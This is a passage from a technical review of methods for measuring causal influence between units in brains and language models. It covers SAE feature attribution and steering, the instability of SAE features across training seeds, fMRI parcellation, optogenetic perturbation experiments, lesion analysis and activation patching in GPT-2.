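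They also used each method to select up to ten features per task, then ablated the whole set on prompts that had not been used to compute the attributions. The sets selected by attribution had larger effects than those selected by correlation, by a rank test or by the probe's coefficient in all 28 combinations. They had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23, but FDFI did better on average in Gemma-2-2B, and the confidence interval for the overall difference included zero. Attribution was therefore not clearly better than FDFI, a good observational method that uses only recorded activity. This comparison was also post hoc, and it favours attribution because those sets were selected to maximise the predicted size of the effect, whereas someone who wants a small, clean change might prefer a different set.

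Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) found that gradients alone can be as poor a guide as a probe to the effect of changing a feature. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give false answers to true-or-false questions and studied a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true. They ablated 16 features at a time and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

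| How they chose the 16 features | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Probe's weights and the features' activity | 17.6% |
| High on both the probe ranking and the gradient ranking | 12.1% |
| Probe's weights alone | 6.1% |
| Gradient alone | 5.4% |
| At random | 0.8% |

The result does not contradict Guo and colleagues, because their attribution multiplies the gradient by the edit. Ablating a feature that is almost never active is a small edit, even if the feature's gradient is large. The best selection used no gradients. It combined the probe's weights with how active each feature was, and did almost as well as removing the probe's entire direction, which flipped 18.1% of answers. Tiwari and colleagues studied only one model, one layer and one task. In the test of which way answers moved, 86 of 90 flips were from true to false and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips did not make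 the model more honest.

### Features that respond to words and features that produce them

The texts used to label a feature may not show how it affects the output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered features that activated most strongly on disclaimers in which an AI says it is an AI. Steering them instead switched one model to a contemplative voice and another to speaking as "we".

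In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) score each feature's input and output roles separately. They use the feature's direction to find the 20 words it would most promote as output. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among these words. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the prompt "In my experience," and measure the highest probability and rank that any of these words reaches as the next token.

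They computed both scores for 100 random features in every layer of two Gemma-2 models. Few features scored high on both. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Steering with it had no effect until the steering was strong enough to make the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair.

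Dropping features with low output scores improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs had ranked among the weakest methods. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's published scores, but their own run without the filter already scored higher than those. Compared with that run, the filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. The filter is itself an intervention, but it needs only one forward pass per feature and no examples of the desired behaviour.

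### Correlations that improved steering

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) makes the best case for choosing features by correlation. Its method records features while the model generates answers and correlates each feature's activity with whether the answer was right. One version steers with the most positively correlated feature in every layer. Another first tests those features and keeps only the ones that improve performance when amplified.

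In Gemma-2-2B, steering with one feature per layer raised accuracy on the MMLU exam from 52.2% to 55.5%. Steering changed far fewer answers than fine-tuning did for a similar gain, and a smaller share of its changes were for the worse. It also raised the refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 47% to 74%, though this test had only 108 examples and the results varied considerably between runs.

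Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Forcing the unsteered model to answer with one of the four letters raised its MMLU score to 55.4%, almost the whole gain from steering. Cho and colleagues reply that steering still reached 55.1% after they removed every feature related to formatting. This is reasonable, but the features they kept could also make the model more likely to reply with a letter. Their control, which steered with randomly chosen features, scored 6%, while guessing would give 25%. Random steering apparently broke the model, so the control was easy to beat.

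Steering also made some results worse. In one run at normal strength, the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 2% to 22%. On a set of school mathematics problems, average accuracy fell from 54% to 40%, though results varied greatly between runs. Subtracting features that correlated negatively with success was much worse, cutting accuracy on one test of social bias from 75% to 12%. A feature that is active when the model fails evidently does not always cause the failure.

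### When a correlation is enough for a shortlist

CorrSteer tests each shortlisted feature, which directly measures how good its shortlist was. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of the 31 shortlisted features passed for HarmBench and 24 for MMLU, but only 5 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A shortlist in which 5 of 31 features work is still useful if testing them takes little compute, since the model's SAEs have about 32,000 features per layer, but it would be a bad basis for steering without a test.

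A shortlist of features is more reliable than the ranking within it. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared four statistical rules for choosing features. On all three of their tasks, steering with the features chosen by each rule worked better than no steering. They then kept the top 50 features under a rule and replaced the next 50 with 50 picked at random from those ranked 51 to 150. Some of the 32 random sets steered better than the original top 100. One reason may be that an SAE often splits a concept into several similar features, and some of these get low scores even though they steer well.

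Some statistics that take little compute can also help predict the side effects of steering. Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistently each feature steered the model and how much it disturbed other features (*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*). Statistics such as how often a feature is active together with others partly predicted both. The most useful statistics differed between models, so a researcher has to steer some features in a new model before relying on such predictions for the rest.

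A correlational score is most likely to produce a good shortlist when it is computed on the same tokens that the intervention will edit and accounts for how active the feature is. The first condition avoids the problem with Guo and colleagues' probe, which could not detect some features, and the second explains much of the difference between Tiwari and colleagues' selections. The score must also come from prompts on which the feature's activity varies.

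Gradients are a better first screen when the output is a number, such as the probability of a known answer, because one backward pass per prompt covers all features. Correlation is easier to use when the outcome is a judgement about a long generated text, such as whether the model refused, because that judgement has no simple gradient.

Neither screen can show that the features it leaves out do not matter. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on every prompt in a sample, and the model refuses harmful requests only when that activation is above 2. The feature never varies, so it has no correlation with refusal. A small change from 4 has no effect, so the gradient is 0. But ablating the feature by setting its activation to 0 would stop every refusal.

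## Choosing the units between which influence is measured

Before measuring influence between parts of a brain or a model, a researcher has to decide what the parts are. In fMRI this means grouping voxels into regions, and in a language model it often means training an SAE to find features. The same recordings or interventions can give a different graph if the researcher chooses different units.

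### When one region contains two signals

Suppose that a brain contains four groups of neurons. X drives A, B drives Z, and there are no other connections:

A = X + *e*₁, Z = B + *e*₂,

where X, B and the two noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. A researcher mistakenly treats A and B as one region and records their average, P = (A + B)/2.

A has no connection to Z, and B has none to X. But when A and B are recorded together as P, P correlates with X at 0.58 and with Z at 0.41, so it looks like a relay between them. Partial correlation adds a false connection between X and Z. They are unrelated, but P depends on both X and B, so adjusting for P gives X and Z a partial correlation of −0.32. If the researcher had recorded A and B separately, the partial correlation of X and Z would be 0.

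Interventions on the region can also mislead. Raising X by 1 raises P by 0.5. Stimulating the whole region so that A and B each rise by 0.5 raises both P and Z by 0.5. Both measurements are correct, but combining them suggests that raising X by 1 would raise Z by 0.5, when Z would not change.

Averaging can also hide a connection. If X excited A and suppressed B equally, P would not respond to X. *Potential Use and Challenges of Functional Connectivity Mapping in Intractable Epilepsy* warns that the average of a region with several different signals may not represent any of them.

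### How researchers divide the brain

Bielczyk and colleagues describe several ways to choose regions for resting scans, where no task can guide the choice. Researchers can use anatomy, but the same location may contain different areas in two people's brains. Anatomical regions are likely to mix signals, and in simulations this mixing harmed every existing method of causal inference for fMRI. Researchers can instead group voxels whose activity varies together, or keep only the strongest component of each anatomical region's signal. In the example, the strongest component is A, because A varies more than B. Keeping only A would remove the false relay but also lose B's influence on Z.

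According to *Structure–function relationships across scales* (Constable, 2026), most atlases of the human brain have 100 to 400 regions, and neuroscientists have not agreed on a single atlas. Each region contains millions of neurons, and even one voxel can contain hundreds of thousands.

The boundaries also seem to depend on what the person is doing. *There is no single functional atlas even for a single individual* (2020) scanned one man in 30 sessions, at rest and during six tasks, and drew a separate atlas from each scan. The boundaries were similar whenever he did the same task, but shifted between tasks. A model given only the sizes of the regions identified the condition with 71% accuracy. The same pattern appeared in two other data sets, and in atlases with about 5,000 regions.

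Critics object that a small change in one region could cause the algorithm to redraw the whole atlas. Constable, a co-author of the study, replies that connectivity within fixed regions also changes with the task, enough to identify the task. This is good evidence that the neurons in a region don't always act as a unit. But the algorithm could still exaggerate how far the boundaries move, because it could exaggerate a real change in the same way every time.

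The boundaries between units also depend on the person. *Individual connectivity-based parcellations reflect functional properties of human auditory cortex* reports that a map drawn during a task resembled the same person's resting map more than it resembled other people's task maps. In nearly all comparisons, though, two resting maps of one person overlapped more than that person's resting and task maps did.

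Luppi, Gellersen and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic evaluation of fMRI data-processing pipelines for consistent functional connectomics*, compared 768 ways to turn a resting scan into a network. The pipelines used four kinds of region, three numbers of regions and different rules for computing and keeping edges. The worst pipelines made two scans of the same person look more than five times as different as the best ones did. A good pipeline also had to distinguish between people, detect the effect of an anaesthetic and be insensitive to head movement. Most pipelines failed at least one test, and some gave a statistically significant effect in the wrong direction in two independent data sets. Other pipelines passed every test in every data set, so careful validation can narrow the choice.

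The choice of atlas matters less for some purposes. Constable notes that models predicting behaviour from connectivity give similar results with any atlas of about 200 to 400 regions, often because they add up many connections into one score. A claim about one particular connection involves no such summing, so the choice of atlas can affect it more. Messé (2019), in *Parcellation influence on the connectivity‐based structure–function relationship in the human brain*, found that the overall match between wiring and activity also depends on the atlas, mainly on its number of regions.

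### Features that split or absorb one another

An SAE divides up a model's activations much as an atlas divides up a brain. It turns an activation vector *h* into a list of feature activations *z*, then uses *z* to compute a reconstruction *ĥ*:

*z* = σ(*W*enc *h* + *b*enc), *ĥ* = *W*dec *z* + *b*dec.

The function σ sets most entries of *z* to 0, and each column of *W*dec is one feature's direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², often with a penalty on the size of *z*. A TopK SAE instead keeps the *k* highest positive scores at each token and sets all others to 0. The training objective does not depend on what later layers do with the activations, so it does not directly favour features that match the model's own units of influence.

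Feature splitting occurs when a larger SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose a small SAE has one feature for dates, and ablating it lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by 1 on every prompt with a date. A larger SAE might have a feature for each month. Ablating the March feature has the full effect on prompts about March and none on the others, so if all months are equally common, its average effect is 1/12. A ranking by average influence could put dates near the top with the first SAE and miss them with the second, although the model is the same.

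Absorption occurs when a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose that activations on every text about sport contain a direction *g*, and those on texts about tennis also contain a direction *s*, where *g* and *s* are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE with one feature for *g* and one for *s* needs a total activation of 2 to reproduce *g* + *s*. An SAE with a tennis feature that points along *g* + *s* needs only √2, about 1.41. If training penalises total activation, it favours the second solution, in which the sport feature is inactive on texts about tennis.

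The two features are then never active together, although every text about tennis is about sport. Ablating the sport feature has no effect on those texts, even if later layers use *g* there. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the general topic in texts about tennis.

### Why two training runs find different features

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds.

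Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if the two features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% in at most 5%. Even with training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features reappeared in at most 5% of the other SAEs. The two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so their figures are not directly comparable.

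An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning reproducible features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was close to the reference after only 5 million tokens, but 2% of features had a strict match in the reference. With 50 million tokens, the share rose to 29%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features would converge with enough data, but only if a single best set of features exists and training finds it.

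There may be no single best set of units. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different seeds often represent the same part of activation space along different axes. Features that rarely reappeared across seeds lay mostly within a subspace that did reappear. They also generated artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

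The apparent influences depend on the choice of axes. Suppose that activations spread evenly over a plane with coordinates *x* and *y*, and that the output equals *x*. One SAE has a feature along each axis. Raising the first feature by 1 raises the output by 1, and raising the second does nothing. Another SAE has its features along axes rotated by 45 degrees, so raising either feature by 1 changes the output by 0.71. A graph of influences on the output has one edge for the first SAE and two weaker edges for the second, though both graphs describe the same computation.

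Plausible labels don't help choose between dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic labelling still gave plausible descriptions of the features, but far fewer features reappeared across seeds than in the trained model.

### How much of an attribution graph survives a new seed

In November 2026, Karl Li published two studies of what changes with the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M from six seeds. Each SAE had 16,384 features and kept 32 active at each token. An edge in the paper's attribution graphs is the derivative of a layer 4 feature's score with respect to a layer 3 feature's activation, computed through the original model instead of through transcoders.

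Li tried to reconstruct one seed's graph from another's, either by matching features one to one or by writing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other seed. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than a graph without edges.

| Part of the first seed's graph | What Li used from the second seed | Score |
|---|---|---|
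| Whole graph | One matching feature for each feature | 0.22 |
| Whole graph | Combinations of a few features | 0.57 |
| Edges between active features | Combinations, drawing on all features | 0.85 |
| Edges between active features | Combinations, drawing only on active features | 0.47 |

Combinations worked much better than single matches, and only 20% of feature directions could be written with a single direction from the other seed. But attribution graphs usually include only active features, and with that restriction the score fell from 0.85 to 0.47. Most of the loss came from features that narrowly missed the activity cutoff. Restoring the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73%, compared with 11% for a random tenth. Two further training runs with the same starting weights but a different order of training data lost nearly as much, so fixing the starting weights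 would not solve the problem.

The cutoff also causes errors within a single dictionary. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, zeroing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. A graph that assumes a fixed set of active features misses these changes. Recomputing the set reduced the median error in predicted feature activations from 0.739 to 0.121 in one pair. In a test on grammar, however, recomputing the set made predictions of the change in the model's output less accurate.

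### Ablating a feature's match in another dictionary

Two features can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs, so matching directions don't ensure matching effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested the effects directly in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and matched every sampled feature to one in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li ablated the sampled feature and its match separately and compared the resulting changes in the network's output on 500 new images. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from ablating the sampled feature.

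| Network and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features or when the second SAE had random directions, so the passes were not accidental. But similarity was not enough for a pair to pass, since 208 of the 512 pairs with the most similar features at layer 6 of DINOv2 failed.

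The size of the dictionary may matter a great deal. In a preliminary experiment on layer 11 of DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed with 6,144 features per SAE, and 70% passed when Li halved the number of features. The study does not show whether this holds for language models.

Comparing what two features add to the activations at the edited layer predicted the outcome with errors in at most 1.3% of pairs. This check is much faster because it doesn't run the later layers. In one failure, two features looked alike at the edited layer but had clearly different effects on the output, and the difference persisted on a fresh set of images.

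### Hierarchies built from co-activation

Some researchers try to organise features into hierarchies, with general concepts such as "bird" above specific ones such as "chicken". Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested six types of SAE. For five of them, they built the hierarchy from co-activation on 500,000 images, placing feature A above feature B if A was usually active whenever B was. The sixth has a built-in hierarchy. They evaluated the results on another 500,000 images.

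Some groupings made sense, but most hierarchies had little structure beyond two levels. Absorption was a persistent problem, including a softer form in which the general feature stays active but weakens as the specific one strengthens. In the type with a built-in hierarchy, features consistently activated together by design, but the supposedly specific features were often no more specific than the general ones above them.

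The type of SAE strongly affected the graph. On the same image vectors from a network called CLIP, a standard TopK SAE gave about 3,000 edges and another type gave about 6,200. A third gave none, because its training discourages similar features from being active together. A co-activation graph therefore partly reflects how the SAE was designed. Its edges also can't represent influence, because they connect features within one layer.

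Grandien and colleagues report that the graphs' statistics were stable across three seeds, and conclude that the structures are not sensitive to the training process. The number of edges in the TopK graphs, for example, varied by only about 80. But two graphs can have the same number of edges without sharing any, so this evidence does not show that the same relationships reappear.

### Can several sets of features be valid?

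One reply to these results is that a dictionary doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" instead of a complete list of the features a model uses. Constable similarly accepts atlases as a way to simplify data.

This reply holds for many practical uses. In the example with rotated axes, both SAEs correctly predict the effect of any change in the plane, so someone who wants to steer the model can use either, provided they test the result. Instability also matters less when it affects unimportant features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that rarely reappeared contributed much less to reconstruction and prediction than stable ones. They also built new SAEs from features shared by many seeds, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

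The reply does not work for claims about the model's own parts. The claim that the output depends on one feature is true for the first SAE in the example but false for the second. Claims that a feature is a hub, or that two features have no connection, also depend on which SAE is used.

Another reply is that combinations of features may transfer where single features do not. Li's graph study supports this, because combinations raised the score from 0.22 to 0.57. The ablation study offers much less support. Replacing the matched feature with up to eight features, or with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE, hardly changed the number of pairs that passed. In the setting with the most passes, the number rose from 1,790 to 1,795 with up to eight features and to 1,852 with the weighted sum.

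The two results may be compatible. A combination of features can reproduce another feature's direction even if those features are inactive on the relevant input, but ablating inactive features does nothing. The graph score likewise fell sharply once Li excluded inactive features. But the studies used different kinds of model, so this explanation needs a direct test.

### Making a claim that others can check

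A researcher who claims that one SAE feature influences another should describe the intervention in terms that don't depend on the SAE, ideally by reporting the vector that was added or removed, along with the layer, tokens and prompts. Anyone with the model can then make the same change. The researcher should also measure the effect on the model's output or later activations, because a change in another SAE feature depends on a second SAE.

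Other details help readers to judge whether the features themselves are reproducible:

- the SAE's size, sparsity rule, training data and seed
- how many features have a match in SAEs from other seeds, and the rule for matching them
- how often ablating the match has the same effect, with shuffled matches as a control
- for an attribution graph, which inactive features were close to the cutoff, and how much of the activation the SAE failed to reconstruct
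- for a co-activation graph, how many individual edges reappear, as well as the total number.

Suppose ablating a feature lowers the log-probability of an answer by 0.40, and ablating its match in four other SAEs lowers it by 0.38, 0.41, 0.39 and 0.05. The effect replicates in three of the four. In the last SAE, the researcher can ablate the match together with related features to check whether the original feature has split into several. Removing the original vector from the model would lower the log-probability by 0.40 regardless of which SAE the next researcher uses.

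## What interventions reveal and where they mislead

A researcher who sets a unit's activity directly doesn't have to look for confounders, because earlier variables no longer determine its value. Neuroscientists can do this to single neurons with light, and AI researchers can do it to any component of a model they can run. These experiments have overturned several expectations based on wiring and correlation, but they also cause errors that observational studies don't have.

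### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how neural activity spreads through the head of *C. elegans*, a worm whose wiring diagram is known. They genetically modified worms so that light could activate any neuron and a fluorescent protein would reveal its activity. Every 30 seconds, they aimed a pulse of light at one neuron and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

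Stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second in 1,310 pairs, or 6%. Randi and colleagues call these pairs functionally connected, but explain that they mean effective connections, since a signal may take any route between the two neurons. The shortest route through the wiring averaged 2.1 steps. The statistical test was strict, and the data for many other pairs were inconclusive.

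The results differed considerably from what the wiring suggests. Many directly connected pairs showed no effect. Randi and colleagues also simulated the worm's nervous system from its wiring diagram, estimating the sign of each connection from gene expression. Its predictions fitted the measured responses worse than a constant guess would have. Fitting the strengths and signs of the known connections to the measurements improved the match, but it was still poor.

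One reason is that neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing molecules that diffuse to other cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for much of this release. Fewer pairs of neurons responded, and the responses matched the wiring better. Fifty-three pairs responded in normal worms but not in the mutants, so these neurons may communicate only outside synapses. Some of these signals took less than a second. A language model has no such hidden channel, because its components influence each other only through computations that its file specifies.

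Randi and colleagues also tested whether the measured influences could explain how neurons vary together in an undisturbed worm. Synapse counts predicted these correlations poorly, and the simulation based on wiring did somewhat better. The measured influences predicted them best, especially when the simulated activity started in six particular neurons. The researchers chose those six to give the best match, but they also gave the wiring model its best starting set. Predicting correlations from influences does not show that the influences could be inferred from the correlations, since different circuits can produce the same correlations.

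The experiment had limitations that experiments on models don't have. The modified worms crawled at 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their signalling may also differ from normal. Responses varied between trials and animals, sometimes in sign.

### A visual neuron that suppresses similar neurons

In *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1* (2019), Chettih and Harvey used light to add about six spikes to one excitatory neuron in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched moving stripes. Neighbouring neurons became less active on average, and those with similar preferences to the stimulated neuron were suppressed more than the rest. Their connections might have suggested that similar neurons would amplify one another, because excitatory neurons that respond to similar images have stronger and more frequent connections with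 each other.

Chettih and Harvey compared influence with signal correlation, which measures how similarly two neurons respond to different images, and noise correlation, which measures whether they fluctuate together from trial to trial once the effect of the image is removed. Pairs with higher signal correlation showed more suppression. Higher noise correlation went with more positive influence, but only for neurons close together. Noise correlation between distant neurons may instead come from shared inputs. Inferring excitation from a positive signal correlation would therefore usually have been wrong in this circuit.

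These results are averages over more than 150,000 pairs of neurons. Stimulating a neuron changed another's activity by only about 2% of its normal variation between trials. Chettih and Harvey repeated each stimulation 150 to 200 times, but they estimate that a single pair would need about 2,500 repeats for the signal to be as large as the noise. They also aimed the light at sites without a light-sensitive neuron, to measure how much of the effect came from the light reaching other cells.

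Excitatory connections can produce suppression because a neuron also excites inhibitory neurons. Sadeh and Clopath (2020), in *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks*, calculate the total influence in a linear network from its matrix of connection strengths *W*, as

(1 − *W*)⁻¹,

which adds up the contributions of all routes. In one of their examples, two groups of excitatory neurons excite themselves and each other with strength 0.5, and both drive an inhibitory group that suppresses all three groups with strength 1. If the excitatory groups drive the inhibitory group with strength 0.5 too, adding 1 to the first group's input raises the second by 0.5. If they drive it three times as strongly, the same addition lowers the second group by 0.17. The direct connection between the two groups is the same in both cases. In a larger network model, Mackwood, Naumann and Sprekeler (2021),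 in *Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks*, reproduced the suppression of similar neurons after the inhibitory connections had adapted to the images.

The sign of the effect also depends on how many neurons the experimenter stimulates. In *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues (2025) used light to stimulate between 1 and 100 neurons that preferred the same orientation, while mice looked at a grey screen. They trained a classifier to identify the orientation of real stripes from the activity of the surrounding neurons, then applied it to the activity that the stimulation evoked. Stimulating one or two neurons made the classifier less likely to output their preferred orientation, and stimulating ten or more made it more likely. A claim that these neurons suppress or support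 their preferred orientation is therefore incomplete unless it states how many were stimulated.

### When light reaches several neurons at once

Aiming light at single neurons is difficult, so most experiments illuminate a whole patch of tissue, which reintroduces confounding. Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, simulated three neurons, A, B and C. The light activates A and B, but only B drives C. C then tends to fire after A, and a standard analysis wrongly finds a connection from A to C.

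Their remedy uses the refractory period, the short time after a spike during which a neuron cannot fire again. If A happened to fire just before the pulse, the light fails to activate it. This failure is close to random, so it works like a small experiment on A alone. The estimated influence of A on C is

[P(C fires | A ready) − P(C fires | A refractory)] / [P(A fires | A ready) − P(A fires | A refractory)].

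Suppose a light pulse makes a neuron fire 90% of the time when it is ready and never when it is refractory. If C fires equally often whether or not A was refractory, A's estimated effect on C is 0. If C fires on 30% of pulses when B is ready and on 12% when B is refractory, B's estimated effect is 0.18/0.9, or 0.20. The estimates are biased if whatever made a neuron fire before the pulse also affects C, so Lepperød and colleagues subtract activity from before the stimulation to reduce the bias. They tested the method only in simulations, because they knew of no suitable recordings with known connections.

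Methods of this kind can need a lot of data. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* similarly uses random light stimulation in a simulated fly brain, and its estimates approach the true connections very slowly because each neuron has so many possible targets. Starting from the wiring diagram greatly reduces the data needed, to the extent that the diagram is right. An AI researcher can change exactly one component and let the model compute the others as usual, so this form of confounding doesn't arise unless the component itself mixes several signals.

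### Why single lesions miss joint contributions

Removing units one at a time can mislead even when each removal is exact. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a small network that plays Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. They removed each neuron and connection separately, as an earlier study had done with the transistors of a simulated microprocessor, and then removed them in many combinations.

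Removing neuron 0 made little difference, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. Removing the neuron also removes that connection, so the damage must depend on the neuron still being present. Neuron 0 probably sends a disruptive signal when it cannot inhibit itself, and it sends nothing once removed.

Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value from game theory to combine the results of many removals. They put the units in a random order, removed them one after another, and recorded how much the score fell with each removal. A unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, which they estimated from 1,000 random ones. Suppose a task needs at least one of two identical units. Removing one alone doesn't lower the score, so single lesions give both a value of 0. But in half of all orders a given unit is removed second, and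 the score then falls from 1 to 0, so each unit has a Shapley value of 0.5.

Neuron 0 was the most important in the network by this measure. Results from this method and from single lesions also differed on which neurons made performance worse. But a Shapley value averages over many heavily damaged networks, so it doesn't describe only a unit's role in the intact network.

Neuroscientists have seen similar effects in animals. In the Sprague effect, a second brain lesion partly or completely restores a behaviour that the first disrupted. Fakhar and Hilgetag found a handful of lesion pairs with this effect even in their small network.

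### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching is the usual way to measure a component's influence in a language model. GPT-2 Small's 26-head circuit for predicting names, for example, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An experiment on it has four steps:

- In the clean run, the researcher gives the model this sentence and saves all the activations.
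- In the corrupted run, the model gets a similar sentence that should produce a different answer, for example one with three unrelated names.
- In the patched run, the researcher gives the model the clean sentence again but replaces one head's output with its output from the corrupted run.
- A metric compares the runs. Researchers often use the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

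Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 2.2 in the patched run. The patch lowered it by 0.8, or 27% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. This method is called noising because it inserts the head's corrupted output into the clean run. In denoising, researchers insert the head's clean output into the corrupted run.

Patching a head in this way measures its total influence, since every later component can respond. Path patching isolates one route. For example, an S-Inhibition head helps the model avoid the repeated name, and a later Name Mover head copies a name to the output. To measure how the first head affects the second, the researcher changes only the signal that passes from one to the other and holds the other heads at their clean values. The researcher then inserts the Name Mover's resulting output into a clean run.

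*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that patching takes a full forward pass for every layer and position. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so testing each one at every token of a 15-token sentence takes 2,160 runs. Attribution patching, a common approximation, multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient, as intervention attribution does for SAE features. It estimates the effect of every head with two forward passes and one backward pass, but the estimates are again unreliable for large changes.

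### How the corrupted prompt and the metric change the result

Which heads an experiment can detect depends on the corrupted sentence. Suppose the researcher swaps the two names everywhere, giving "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". A different name is now repeated, but in the same positions. A head that only tracks where a name was repeated produces almost the same output in both runs, so patching it has almost no effect. If the corrupted sentence instead uses three different names, no name is repeated, and patching the same head can have a large effect.

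In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that noising with three unrelated names ranked an attention head in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small second of all 144. With swapped names, the same head would not have ranked in the top 26. The rankings differ because the two experiments change different information.

The metric can matter just as much. Suppose that "Mary" has a raw score of 16 and "John" 13, and that all other words together count as much as one word with a score of 14. The probability of "Mary" is then 84%. Patching a head lowers the scores of both names by 2 and leaves the other words unchanged. The logit difference between the names is still 3, so by that metric the head has no effect, but the probability of "Mary" has fallen to 49%. The head helps the model predict a name, but not choose between the two names. *From Approximation to Emergence*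 (2026) says that the logit difference is often more informative than one word's raw probability. It is a good metric for studying the choice between names, but a researcher who used only the logit difference would miss this head's effect.

### Effects that depend on other components

Noising and denoising can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. For example, two components, A and B, might each have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, without affecting each other.

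| How the output depends on A and B | Noising: effect of removing clean A | Denoising: effect of restoring clean A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if both are 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if at least one is 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 |

*PatchLens* (2026), a tool that explains interpretability methods to non-experts, describes a form of denoising and says that if the output doesn't change, the relevant information was elsewhere. The first row is a counterexample, because the output needs A but restoring A alone has no effect.

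Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the noising effect minus the denoising effect equals an interaction term, which is 1, −1 and 0 in the table. The term is small if the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar, or if the later layers respond almost linearly. On a task of choosing between singular and plural verbs, where the prompts differ by one word, the two methods ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). The correlation was lowest, at 0.10, for GPT-2 XL on a task about years.

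The differences can be large for the heads that matter most. One Name Mover had an effect of 2.58 on the logit difference by denoising, the largest of any head, but only 0.29 by noising. Removing it from a clean run had little effect because the rest of the model largely compensated for its loss. Four backup heads were also among the top 12 by denoising but ranked between 15th and 128th by noising.

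Removing several heads together can reveal effects that single removals cannot, as in the Space Invaders network. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with corrupted ones lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong name when it isn't. Researchers can test all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small, but not all 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets.

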